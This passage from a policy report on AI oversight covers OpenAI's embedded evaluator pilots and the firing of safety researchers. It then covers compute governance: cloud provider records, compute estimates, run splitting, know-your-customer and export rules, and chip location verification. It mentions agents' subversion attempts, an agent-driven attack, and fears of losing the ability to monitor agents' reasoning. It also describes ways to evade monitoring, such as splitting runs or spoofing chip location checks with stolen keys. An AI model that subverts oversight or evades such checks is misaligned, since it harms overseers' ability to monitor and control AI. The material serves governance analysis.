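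The terms still fall short of what Altman promised, since an employee doesn't normally need permission to speak to a colleague. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That work could make models safer, but it gives the public little independent assurance.

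Apollo's most valuable right under its agreement with OpenAI may be the right to describe the agreement's limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats OpenAI's consent to such disclosure as essential to the pilot. If OpenAI removes the evidence behind a conclusion, Apollo can say so and explain how much weaker the conclusion looks without it. Before its own staff started work, Transluce also set out the conditions they would work under, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Readers of the pilots' reports will at least know roughly where the gaps are.

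### Employees as a source of information

Shortly before OpenAI signed these agreements, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October 2026.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*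 (2026) quotes both accounts. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni's work involved other companies and that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter describes. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and says it has never fired anyone for that. It also says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

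The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details of a personnel case private, and the researchers can't easily prove that a stated reason is a pretext. But under either account, the dismissals would probably lead cautious employees to tell evaluators as little as possible. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished them for helping an evaluator. If OpenAI is right, they shared something they shouldn't have, but other employees can't tell what is off limits because the company hasn't said publicly what the three shared.

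The terms of the Apollo pilot make this worse. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with them, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee who suspects that a manager is hiding a problem would therefore probably have to identify themselves to the company first. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

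Requiring confirmation has some merit, since employees can be mistaken and evaluators shouldn't publish rumors. But it leaves Apollo most dependent on OpenAI when the only evidence is what someone said. Private interviews, which METR proposed, would help, as would a written list of subjects that staff may discuss with evaluators without asking permission. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but employees who speak to evaluators have more to lose and need the same protection.

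### Which remedies the evidence supports

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat design. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help finance them through industry fees and assign them to audits, so that developers would no longer choose their own auditors.

The Gujarat trial supports central payment, and the cost needn't be an obstacle. If a high-assurance audit cost $5 million a year, auditing ten developers would cost $50 million, a tiny sum compared with the tens of billions of dollars the largest developers have raised. The weak point is the Federation's opt-in fee, because a developer that expected bad findings could stay out. Every factory in the Gujarat trial was already legally required to have an audit.

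METR's experience is another reason not to expect too much from pooled funding alone. It is already funded by donations, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports, but it still needed OpenAI's approval to publish in June. A central fund would protect an evaluator's income if a developer disliked its report, but the developer could still refuse to give the evaluator access again.

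Evidence from Gujarat also supports random assignment, but the pool of evaluators is very small. Suppose six organisations can examine a frontier developer. If two have commercial ties to the company and two lack the right expertise, the clearinghouse has only two to choose from. Choosing between them by lot would still stop the developer from picking the friendlier one. Random assignment would work better for common tasks, such as checking a developer's published test results, because more organisations are qualified to do them.

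Government control could expose the assignments to political pressure. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and gives this as a reason to use private auditors under public oversight. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight could lack independence too. An administration friendly to one developer might interfere in the choice of that developer's auditor, and a published lottery would make such interference easier to spot.

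Back-checks are the part of the Gujarat package that developers and evaluators could adopt soonest. A second team could take a random sample of the transcripts behind a report, classify the agents' behaviour without seeing the first team's answers, and publish how often the two teams agreed. Disagreement would show readers which findings depend on judgment, though it wouldn't prove bias, because the methods are so uncertain. The developer would have to preserve the models and records. OpenAI deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so nobody could repeat tests on it.

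Giving several evaluators equal access would have a similar effect, though the Gujarat trial didn't test this. The several evaluators in OpenAI's programme have different questions and different access. If Apollo found no attempts at subversion and METR found serious misbehaviour in another set of records, both could be right. Evaluators can check each other's findings only if they examine at least some of the same material. Developers would object that each additional team adds a risk of leaks, so a small shared sample is more realistic than full access for everyone.

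Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Many of the people making these proposals work for evaluators, which would gain from stronger protections. The Gujarat trial did not test cooling-off periods, so the case for them rests on ordinary conflicts of interest, such as that of the evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic while assessing the company.

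After Enron, Congress required a one-year gap before a member of an audit team could take certain senior finance jobs at the client. A similar rule for AI would have greater drawbacks, because few people have worked on frontier training and most of them learned to do it at a developer. A long ban on evaluating any developer would exclude many of the best candidates. A more practical rule would bar people from assessing a recent employer and require them to withdraw from an assessment as soon as they discuss a job with the company being assessed.

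A rule for individuals wouldn't cover a developer that tries to buy the whole evaluator. The Information, as cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign about Goodfire's motives. But an evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a much stronger financial reason to please the developer than any audit fee could give it, and neither pooled funding nor random assignment would remove it.

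## What cloud providers know and what they can cut off

Outside evaluators see what a developer lets them see. A company that rents computing power to the developer has some information of its own, because it has to run the machines and send a bill. It can also switch the machines off. Heim and colleagues want the law to make use of this position, and they give compute providers four roles:

- securing: protecting models, data and buildings from attackers
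- record keeping: storing basic facts about who used how much computing power, and when
- verifying: actively checking who a customer is and whether its jobs match what it has declared
- enforcing: limiting or ending service when a customer breaks a rule

Providers already secure systems and keep records for business reasons. They guard data centres, update the hardware's built-in software, keep customers' jobs apart and run firewalls. Customers remain responsible for their own staff, passwords and code. Heim and colleagues think that if both sides do their part well, these measures stop most opportunistic attackers but would almost certainly fail against a state-backed hacking group.

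Records are most useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators need to connect a computing job to a legal person. Heim and colleagues propose that providers should often keep detailed records themselves and hand them over only when an authority has legal grounds to ask for them. Very large training runs might justify automatic reports.

Verifying a developer's claims takes more effort. If a developer says it trained several small models, which would exempt it from a rule that covers a single large one, the provider could compare that claim with how the chips were running and report any mismatch. Enforcement can be gradual. A provider might refuse to supply a large cluster until the customer proves it has notified the government, or cap the computing power for a suspicious job while someone investigates.

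### What the records reveal

The table lists the information providers hold and how easily a customer could disguise it. "Inference" means running a trained model, for example to answer users' questions.

| Record | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names, addresses, bank details, internet addresses | Who is paying and where they appear to be | Yes, much of it |
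| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The largest job the customer could have run | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use | How busy the chips are; sometimes whether they are training or running a model | Yes, but at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Network traffic between and within servers | Which machines are working together, and on roughly what kind of job | Yes, but possibly at a substantial cost |
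| Activity of chips' processors and memory, which some providers record | How close the chips are to their maximum speed | Yes, but the job would probably run more slowly |
| Code, training data and model settings | What the customer is actually doing | Providers normally don't collect this |

The billing records are the most reliable because the customer has to ask for the chips and pay for them. The identity records are weaker because a well-funded customer could hide behind a shell company. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banks, which may commission an intelligence report on who really owns a high-risk customer.

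Without access to the customer's code or data, a provider can't tell what data a model was trained on, how it is built, what it can do or whether anyone tested it. It also can't tell which model is running, so if a regulator banned one dangerous model, the provider could close the customer's whole account but couldn't reliably shut down only that model. A provider could confirm that a developer spent three months training something very large, but not that the result was the model described in the developer's safety report.

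Cloud services are designed so that providers can't see this information, because customers would not put trade secrets on machines that the provider could read. Confidential computing relies on a sealed area inside some chips. It might one day let a customer prove that it ran a required test, but it also makes it harder for a provider to inspect the work of a customer that doesn't want to prove anything.

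### Recognising a training run

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running. In 2024, a frontier training run was fairly distinctive. Tens of thousands of chips ran at a steady rate for weeks, exchanged data in regular patterns and had little contact with the outside internet. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already measured such activity to help customers' jobs run better.

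A provider could start with the few customers who have enough chips for frontier training. It would verify their identities, ask what they planned to do, and compare their answers with the output of an automatic classifier. People would look into unclear cases.

The published accuracy figures are encouraging but were measured under easier conditions. Classifiers trained on a public set of more than 3,000 jobs identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model designs a job used. Most of the data came from jobs run on a few kinds of hardware by researchers who had no reason to hide anything.

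Even 95% accuracy might not be good enough. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a year and a rule covers ten of them. A classifier that correctly labels 95% of the covered jobs and 95% of the rest would catch nine or ten covered jobs but wrongly flag about 50 others, so more than four in five of its alerts would be false.

Training runs have also become harder to recognize because developers now use much more reinforcement learning. The model's practice attempts in this kind of training involve the same sort of computing as answering customers, so a provider could easily mistake part of a training run for ordinary inference. A classifier built on training runs from 2024 would need new examples, and probably only the developers could supply them.

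### Estimating the size of a run

A provider can estimate how much computing power a job used even if it doesn't know what the job was:

total operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the job actually achieves. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so it is well below 100%. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilization for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

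100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

The next table compares this run with three legal thresholds in force in December 2026. The American export rule uses a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The example chip has a TPP of 16,000 if it works with 16-bit numbers.

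| Law | Threshold | The example run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations in training | Passes it after about 3 days and ends at 31 times the threshold |
| California's SB 53, definition of a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Passes it after about 29 days and ends at 3 times the threshold |
| US export rule on remote access | More than 12 million TPP available to companies from certain countries | Would pass it with just over 750 chips, if the customer were such a company |

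The EU and California laws measure the computation used to develop a model, while the export rule measures the computing capacity available to a customer. A customer with 750 of these chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations at the same utilization. The export rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the frontier laws do, but only if they have ties to particular countries.

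The main uncertainty in the estimate is utilization, which the provider has to guess. At 30%, the example falls to about 2.3 × 10^26, and at 50% it rises to 3.9 × 10^26. Both are well over California's threshold, but the estimate for a smaller run could fall above or below it depending on the guess. Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10^26. The formula above gives about 1.6 × 10^26 for that many chips, and 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26.

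Direct measurements of the chips give a better figure than billing records. But any total for a customer is only an upper limit for a single model, because the customer may have used its chips for many jobs. The EU and California both require the developer, not the provider, to do this calculation, so the provider's figure would mainly be a check on what the developer reported.

### Splitting a run

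A customer could try to avoid notice by dividing a training run among several accounts or providers. This resembles "structuring" in banking, where someone breaks up a large payment to avoid an automatic report. The EU and California count all the training behind a model, so a developer that splits a run still has to comply, but splitting makes the run harder for anyone else to notice.

A single provider can fairly easily link accounts that work on the same job, because it sees the traffic between them. Detecting a job spread across several providers is much harder, because they would have to share information about customers without breaking competition law or giving away secrets.

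Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run across cloud providers is impractical at the frontier. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing power as the last, so a developer would need more than ten large providers to keep each part below a threshold set just above existing models. The argument is weaker for a model only slightly over the threshold, which a developer could train using two providers.

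It also relied on the chips for a large run having to be in one place, which has become less true. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several of its data centres in 2023. In May 2025 Prime Intellect released a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that it had trained with reinforcement learning on machines scattered around the world. That model was far smaller than a frontier model, so it doesn't show that a developer could hide a frontier run this way.

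Researchers disagree about how reliably providers will be able to detect split workloads. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2025) that providers can probably detect them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that training methods needing less communication between sites will make splitting easier and detection harder. Fist and Egan both worked on Heim and colleagues' paper, so this disagreement is among people who broadly support this kind of oversight. For now, detection seems plausible when a customer makes little effort to hide the splitting, but unproven when the customer is determined to hide it.

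### Capability gained after training

Even a perfect estimate of a model's training is a weaker guide than it used to be to what the model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three ways to get more capability from a model without improving the model itself. Users can give it more computing power for each question, build better software around it or combine it with something its developer never had, such as classified data. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

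The first of these had already weakened training thresholds when OpenAI released o1. Goemans and colleagues report that a later technique made a Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training would have.

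A compute provider would probably notice if a customer suddenly used much more computing power for inference, but it couldn't tell whether one user was pushing a model to its limits or a million users were asking for recipes. It would be even less likely to notice improvements in the software around the model, which may need little extra computing power. Goemans and colleagues cite the complex system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. Even an accurate record of the model's training would have given no warning of that system.

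The training estimate remains useful despite these gains. New abilities are still likely to appear first in very large runs, so the estimate is an easy way to decide which developers deserve attention, though it is a poor way to judge whether a model is safe.

### Developers' own data centres and the view from space

Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, where no outside company keeps the records or can turn off the chips. Extending the rules to these sites would not be enough, because a company that supplies itself has strong reasons to misreport what it uses. A provider that owns part of its customer has similar reasons. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for the data centres themselves.

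President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required owners to tell the government the location of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is the peak speed of the 100,000 chips in the example. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Outsiders can still find the data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, does this by combining satellite images with building permits and company announcements. Its analysts look at a data centre's cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it can remove, and so how much power the chips inside could use. The project covered 13 large American sites when it launched in November 2025. Epoch estimated that these held about 15% of the AI computing power that chip companies had delivered worldwide.

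If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site with 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips. This calculation gives a rough check on the number of chips a developer reports. A company that reported 100,000 chips at a site with cooling for 300,000 would need to explain the difference.

Satellite images show a data centre's capacity but not how it is used. The same building could be training a frontier model, answering customers' queries or waiting for its chips to arrive. Smaller sites and rented space in ordinary data centres are also easy to miss. But satellite monitoring doesn't require anyone's permission, and it works equally well on developers that don't rent their computing power.

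### The customer-identification rule

The United States came close to making providers check their foreign customers. Trump's executive order of January 2021 targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers, and Biden's 2023 order added the training of large AI models. The Department of Commerce combined the two orders in a draft rule published on 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

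Under the draft rule, American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those that used their services for large AI training runs. The Secretary of Commerce could also have restricted customers from particular foreign jurisdictions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). "IaaS", or infrastructure as a service, is the usual trade name for renting out raw computing power.

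Critics mostly objected that the draft covered foreign customers of every size. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* warned that checking identity mainly at sign-up would cost a lot without a proportionate reduction in risk, and recommended managing risk throughout the life of an account. This seems right for hackers, who can open an account with a stolen identity. The objection matters less for frontier training, because a customer would have to maintain a false identity while paying enormous bills for months.

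In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the i2Coalition, an industry group, wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would cost little, and false certifications might be punishable. But the provider would add no information of its own, even though its billing records could contradict a false claim.

Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University took a middle position in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They supported the identity checks but wanted to delay the AI reporting until allies agreed to adopt similar rules. Heim and colleagues, whose scheme also depends on other countries joining, suggest that providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which might make allies more willing to join.

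The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), and the draft then stalled. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the draft's AI reporting provisions lost much of their basis, although his own 2021 order remained in force. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the draft as neither enacted nor finalized in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025.

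### Know-your-customer checks through export law

The American government has since brought back know-your-customer (KYC) checks through its controls on chip exports. A final rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January allows case-by-case licences for sales to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that the buyer will run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely, and must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Data centres in China therefore have to screen customers for the American government, which will have trouble checking how well they do it.

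A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is based there.

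To address splitting, the rule adds up the computing power that such companies can use across "linked data centers", which share work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also covers customers that train or supply models for restricted companies, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, so using an intermediary in a third country doesn't automatically avoid the rule.

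Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include restricted companies. A refusal to answer is a warning sign under the rule, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the consequence more strongly, as a legal presumption that the supplier knows of a violation if the data centre can't or won't give enough information. Both the supplier and the data centre therefore have good reason to find out who the customers are. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

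The rule may not survive in its present form. The Bureau had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and WilmerHale thinks it's unclear whether the Bureau has the authority for everything in the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

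These rules apply according to where a company has its headquarters, regardless of whether its models are dangerous or whether it has followed its safety framework. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer to addressing those concerns. It would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers training the most powerful models and to be able to shut down those customers' jobs. SB 53, which became law a year after the veto, left out both duties.

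### What banks pay for the same checks

Banks have decades of experience with know-your-customer (KYC) rules. An American bank has to identify its customers, find out who owns any corporate customers, watch for unusual payments and report suspicious ones to the Treasury. It must also report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split up a transaction to avoid that report. The AI laws have no separate offence for splitting up a training run.

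Much of this effort goes on false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks about their work in 2017. That year the banks spent about $2.4 billion on these duties and examined roughly 16 million alerts, which led to about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. About 96% of the alerts therefore ended without a report, and law enforcement followed up on a median of only 4% of the reports. The industry wants lighter rules, so it had reason to publicise these numbers. A report can be useful years later without the bank hearing about it.

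Cloud providers could investigate frontier customers more thoroughly because so few customers can afford frontier training. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the 90-day run in the example costs about $430 million, and a $100,000 investigation of the customer would add less than 0.03%. The same investigation would be wildly disproportionate for every small business that rents a server, which is why the breadth of the 2024 draft mattered so much.

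Enforcement mistakes would cost far more than the checks. At the same price, stopping 100,000 chips for a day wastes almost $5 million, not counting any delay to the developer's products. A provider should therefore ask questions before it stops a job, unless the danger is immediate.

The banks also show why supervision matters. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $3 billion after it left most of its transactions unmonitored for years, while criminals moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts. TD did this despite a legal duty to watch its customers, and a cloud provider without such a duty has even less reason to look closely at a customer that pays on time.

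### When Microsoft cut off a customer

Microsoft's dispute with Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, shows how a cloud provider can enforce its own terms of service. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the agency was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

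Journalists discovered the use through leaked documents and people with inside knowledge. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft was investigating a different question, but its review shows how much a provider can miss when it doesn't know what to look for.

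After the August report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers for a second review. The review relied on the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages between staff. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that to honor its privacy commitments, the company had not looked at the customer's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

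So the ordinary records were enough once someone had explained what they might mean. Without that explanation, a large amount of storage in the Netherlands could have belonged to any government department or film company. A frontier developer's provider would probably need similar help. It might have clear evidence that a large model had been running on a certain date, but it would need an employee, an evaluator or a reporter to say that the model should not have been running.

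On 25 September, seven weeks after the story appeared, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It kept its other contracts, including its cybersecurity work for Israel. Heim and colleagues consider this kind of account-level enforcement highly feasible, and Microsoft could apply it narrowly because the unit's services had separate subscriptions.

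By then the files were apparently gone. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the first story. Its sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, so the surveillance may have continued after Microsoft ended its own part in it.

A frontier developer would find it harder to move than a customer that only has to copy stored files, which takes just spare disks and a fast connection. A developer that lost 100,000 chips in the middle of a training run would have to find another unused cluster of that size. It could save the half-trained model and wait, but the wait might last months. A cut-off would be much more effective against a developer with a single provider than against one that already rents from several.

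## What chip suppliers know and what they can control

A developer that loses its cloud provider can look for another one, or buy chips and run them itself. Either way, the chips come from a few companies. These suppliers control a scarcer resource than server space, but most never deal with the developer and know little about how it uses the chips.

### From ASML to the data centre

The chip supply chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Its most important customer is TSMC in Taiwan, which made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC manufactures AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. Server makers such as Super Micro and Dell build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into computers, which they sell to cloud companies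 and data centres, sometimes through distributors.

| Supplier | What it knows about the next buyer | What it can refuse before delivery | What it can refuse afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASML | Which factory uses each machine | Machines | Maintenance and spare parts |
| TSMC | The chip designer's name and the chip's full layout | Manufacturing | Almost nothing |
| Nvidia and AMD | Direct customers and, for big orders, usually the planned data centre | Chips | Repairs, support and software updates |
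| Server makers | The buyer, the delivery address and the type of system | Servers | Repairs under warranty |
| Distributors | The buyer's name, address and stated purpose | Stock | Very little |

The suppliers with the most leverage over AI developers tend to know the least about them. If TSMC stopped making AI chips, every frontier developer would soon be unable to expand. But TSMC couldn't cut off just one developer, because a batch of Nvidia chips might go to any of Nvidia's customers. A server maker knows where its servers are delivered, but it has less leverage because a buyer it turns away can try another server maker.

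Nvidia deals directly with many of the largest chip buyers, and losing access to its chips would hurt most of them. But it has rivals, and Anthropic, for example, already uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's.

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical goods that a seller can count and withhold. This is true only until delivery, because an installed chip runs without Nvidia's permission and its owner can sell it to a buyer unknown to Nvidia. Nvidia says it gives no service or support to smuggled systems (Tom's Hardware, *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*), which makes them harder to keep running but does not disable them.

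ASML keeps more control because its machines need regular expert maintenance. The Match Act, a bill before the US Congress in December 2026, would require companies like ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that an earlier version would have banned the servicing.

Nvidia's main leverage over an existing customer is that it can refuse the next order. This matters to a frontier developer, which needs new chips every year, but much less to a smuggler, who can set up a new company for each purchase.

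### Working out where a chip is

Location verification could give suppliers some information after the sale. GPS is a poor way to do it, because satellite signals may not reach inside a data centre and someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. A better method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes it in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*:

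1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from that chip's key and isn't a recording of an old answer.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the message could have travelled in the time.

The message has to go both ways, so the formula is:

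maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request is sent, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away.

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in a Malaysian data centre. Hainan, an island in the far south of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it.

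The reply doesn't show that the chip is in the right building, or even in Malaysia, since parts of Indonesia are also within 1,000 km. It doesn't show who is using the chip, because a company in Beijing could be renting it over the internet. It also doesn't show what the chip is computing or whether it will be moved later.

Network delay makes a chip look farther away than it is. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance, so a slow connection that takes 30 milliseconds gives a limit of 3,000 km, which includes southern China. A fast reply can clear a chip. Because a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, it justifies only another test or a visit. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

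No signal can travel faster than light, but a smuggler can fool a location check that assumes too low a speed. Internet traffic often takes winding routes, so a verifier might assume an average speed of only 100,000 km per second and treat a 20-millisecond reply as coming from within 1,000 km. A smuggler in Hainan with a private, direct fibre line could reply that quickly from farther away. The verifier can prevent this by assuming the full speed of fibre, but then it needs more landmark servers close to the chips it is checking. Microwave links carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a 10-millisecond reply could come from up to 1,500 km away, which is still well short of the distance to Hainan.

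Stealing the key is a more serious attack. If a smuggler extracts the key and puts it on an ordinary computer in Malaysia, that computer can answer quickly while the chip runs in China, and the check will measure the distance to the computer instead of the chip. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would normally have to repeat the theft for every chip. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports location checks, admits that software versions are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that faking the location of many thousands of chips would be hard. A design flaw that let thieves copy keys in bulk would undermine that argument.

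*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that the method also works less well near borders. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could confirm that a chip was outside China only if the chip's reply took less than 1.4 milliseconds. Few ordinary connections are that fast unless the chip is very close to the server.

IAPS estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this version as feasible in the near term and strongly tamper-resistant hardware as needing more research. But no version can locate a chip that is switched off. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. For this reason, IAPS's *Near-Term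 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests combining the electronic check with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia announced a location tool, later named Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It was optional, so it was nearly useless against smugglers. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a single large training run can use.

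The customer installs a program, Fleet Intelligence, that reports its chips' temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to assess location. According to Nvidia, the program can collect signed proof that a chip is genuine and untampered, but only from its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This excludes the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and the gap is significant because smugglers have sold many Hopper chips. The hardware may not be the obstacle, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports successful demonstrations of the delay method on H100s.

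A customer who controls the server can also remove the program. Nvidia would notice that it had stopped reporting, but the company has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The threat of losing future chips may be enough to make honest buyers comply. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company that sells in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval.

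Nvidia opposes any feature that would let someone turn off a chip remotely. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A location check can become a kill switch if chips stop working when they get no reply. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that whoever ran the landmark servers that answer these checks could then disable a particular chip by ignoring its messages.

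Such a switch would give a chip supplier the power to stop a dangerous training run, which it lacks today. It would also let a thief or hostile government that gained control of it shut down data centres around the world. That risk is a strong enough argument against the switch on its own, though Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign buyers won't want chips that the US government can turn off.

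### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the US Department of Commerce require some way of knowing where exported AI chips are. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports that on 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed that bill by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

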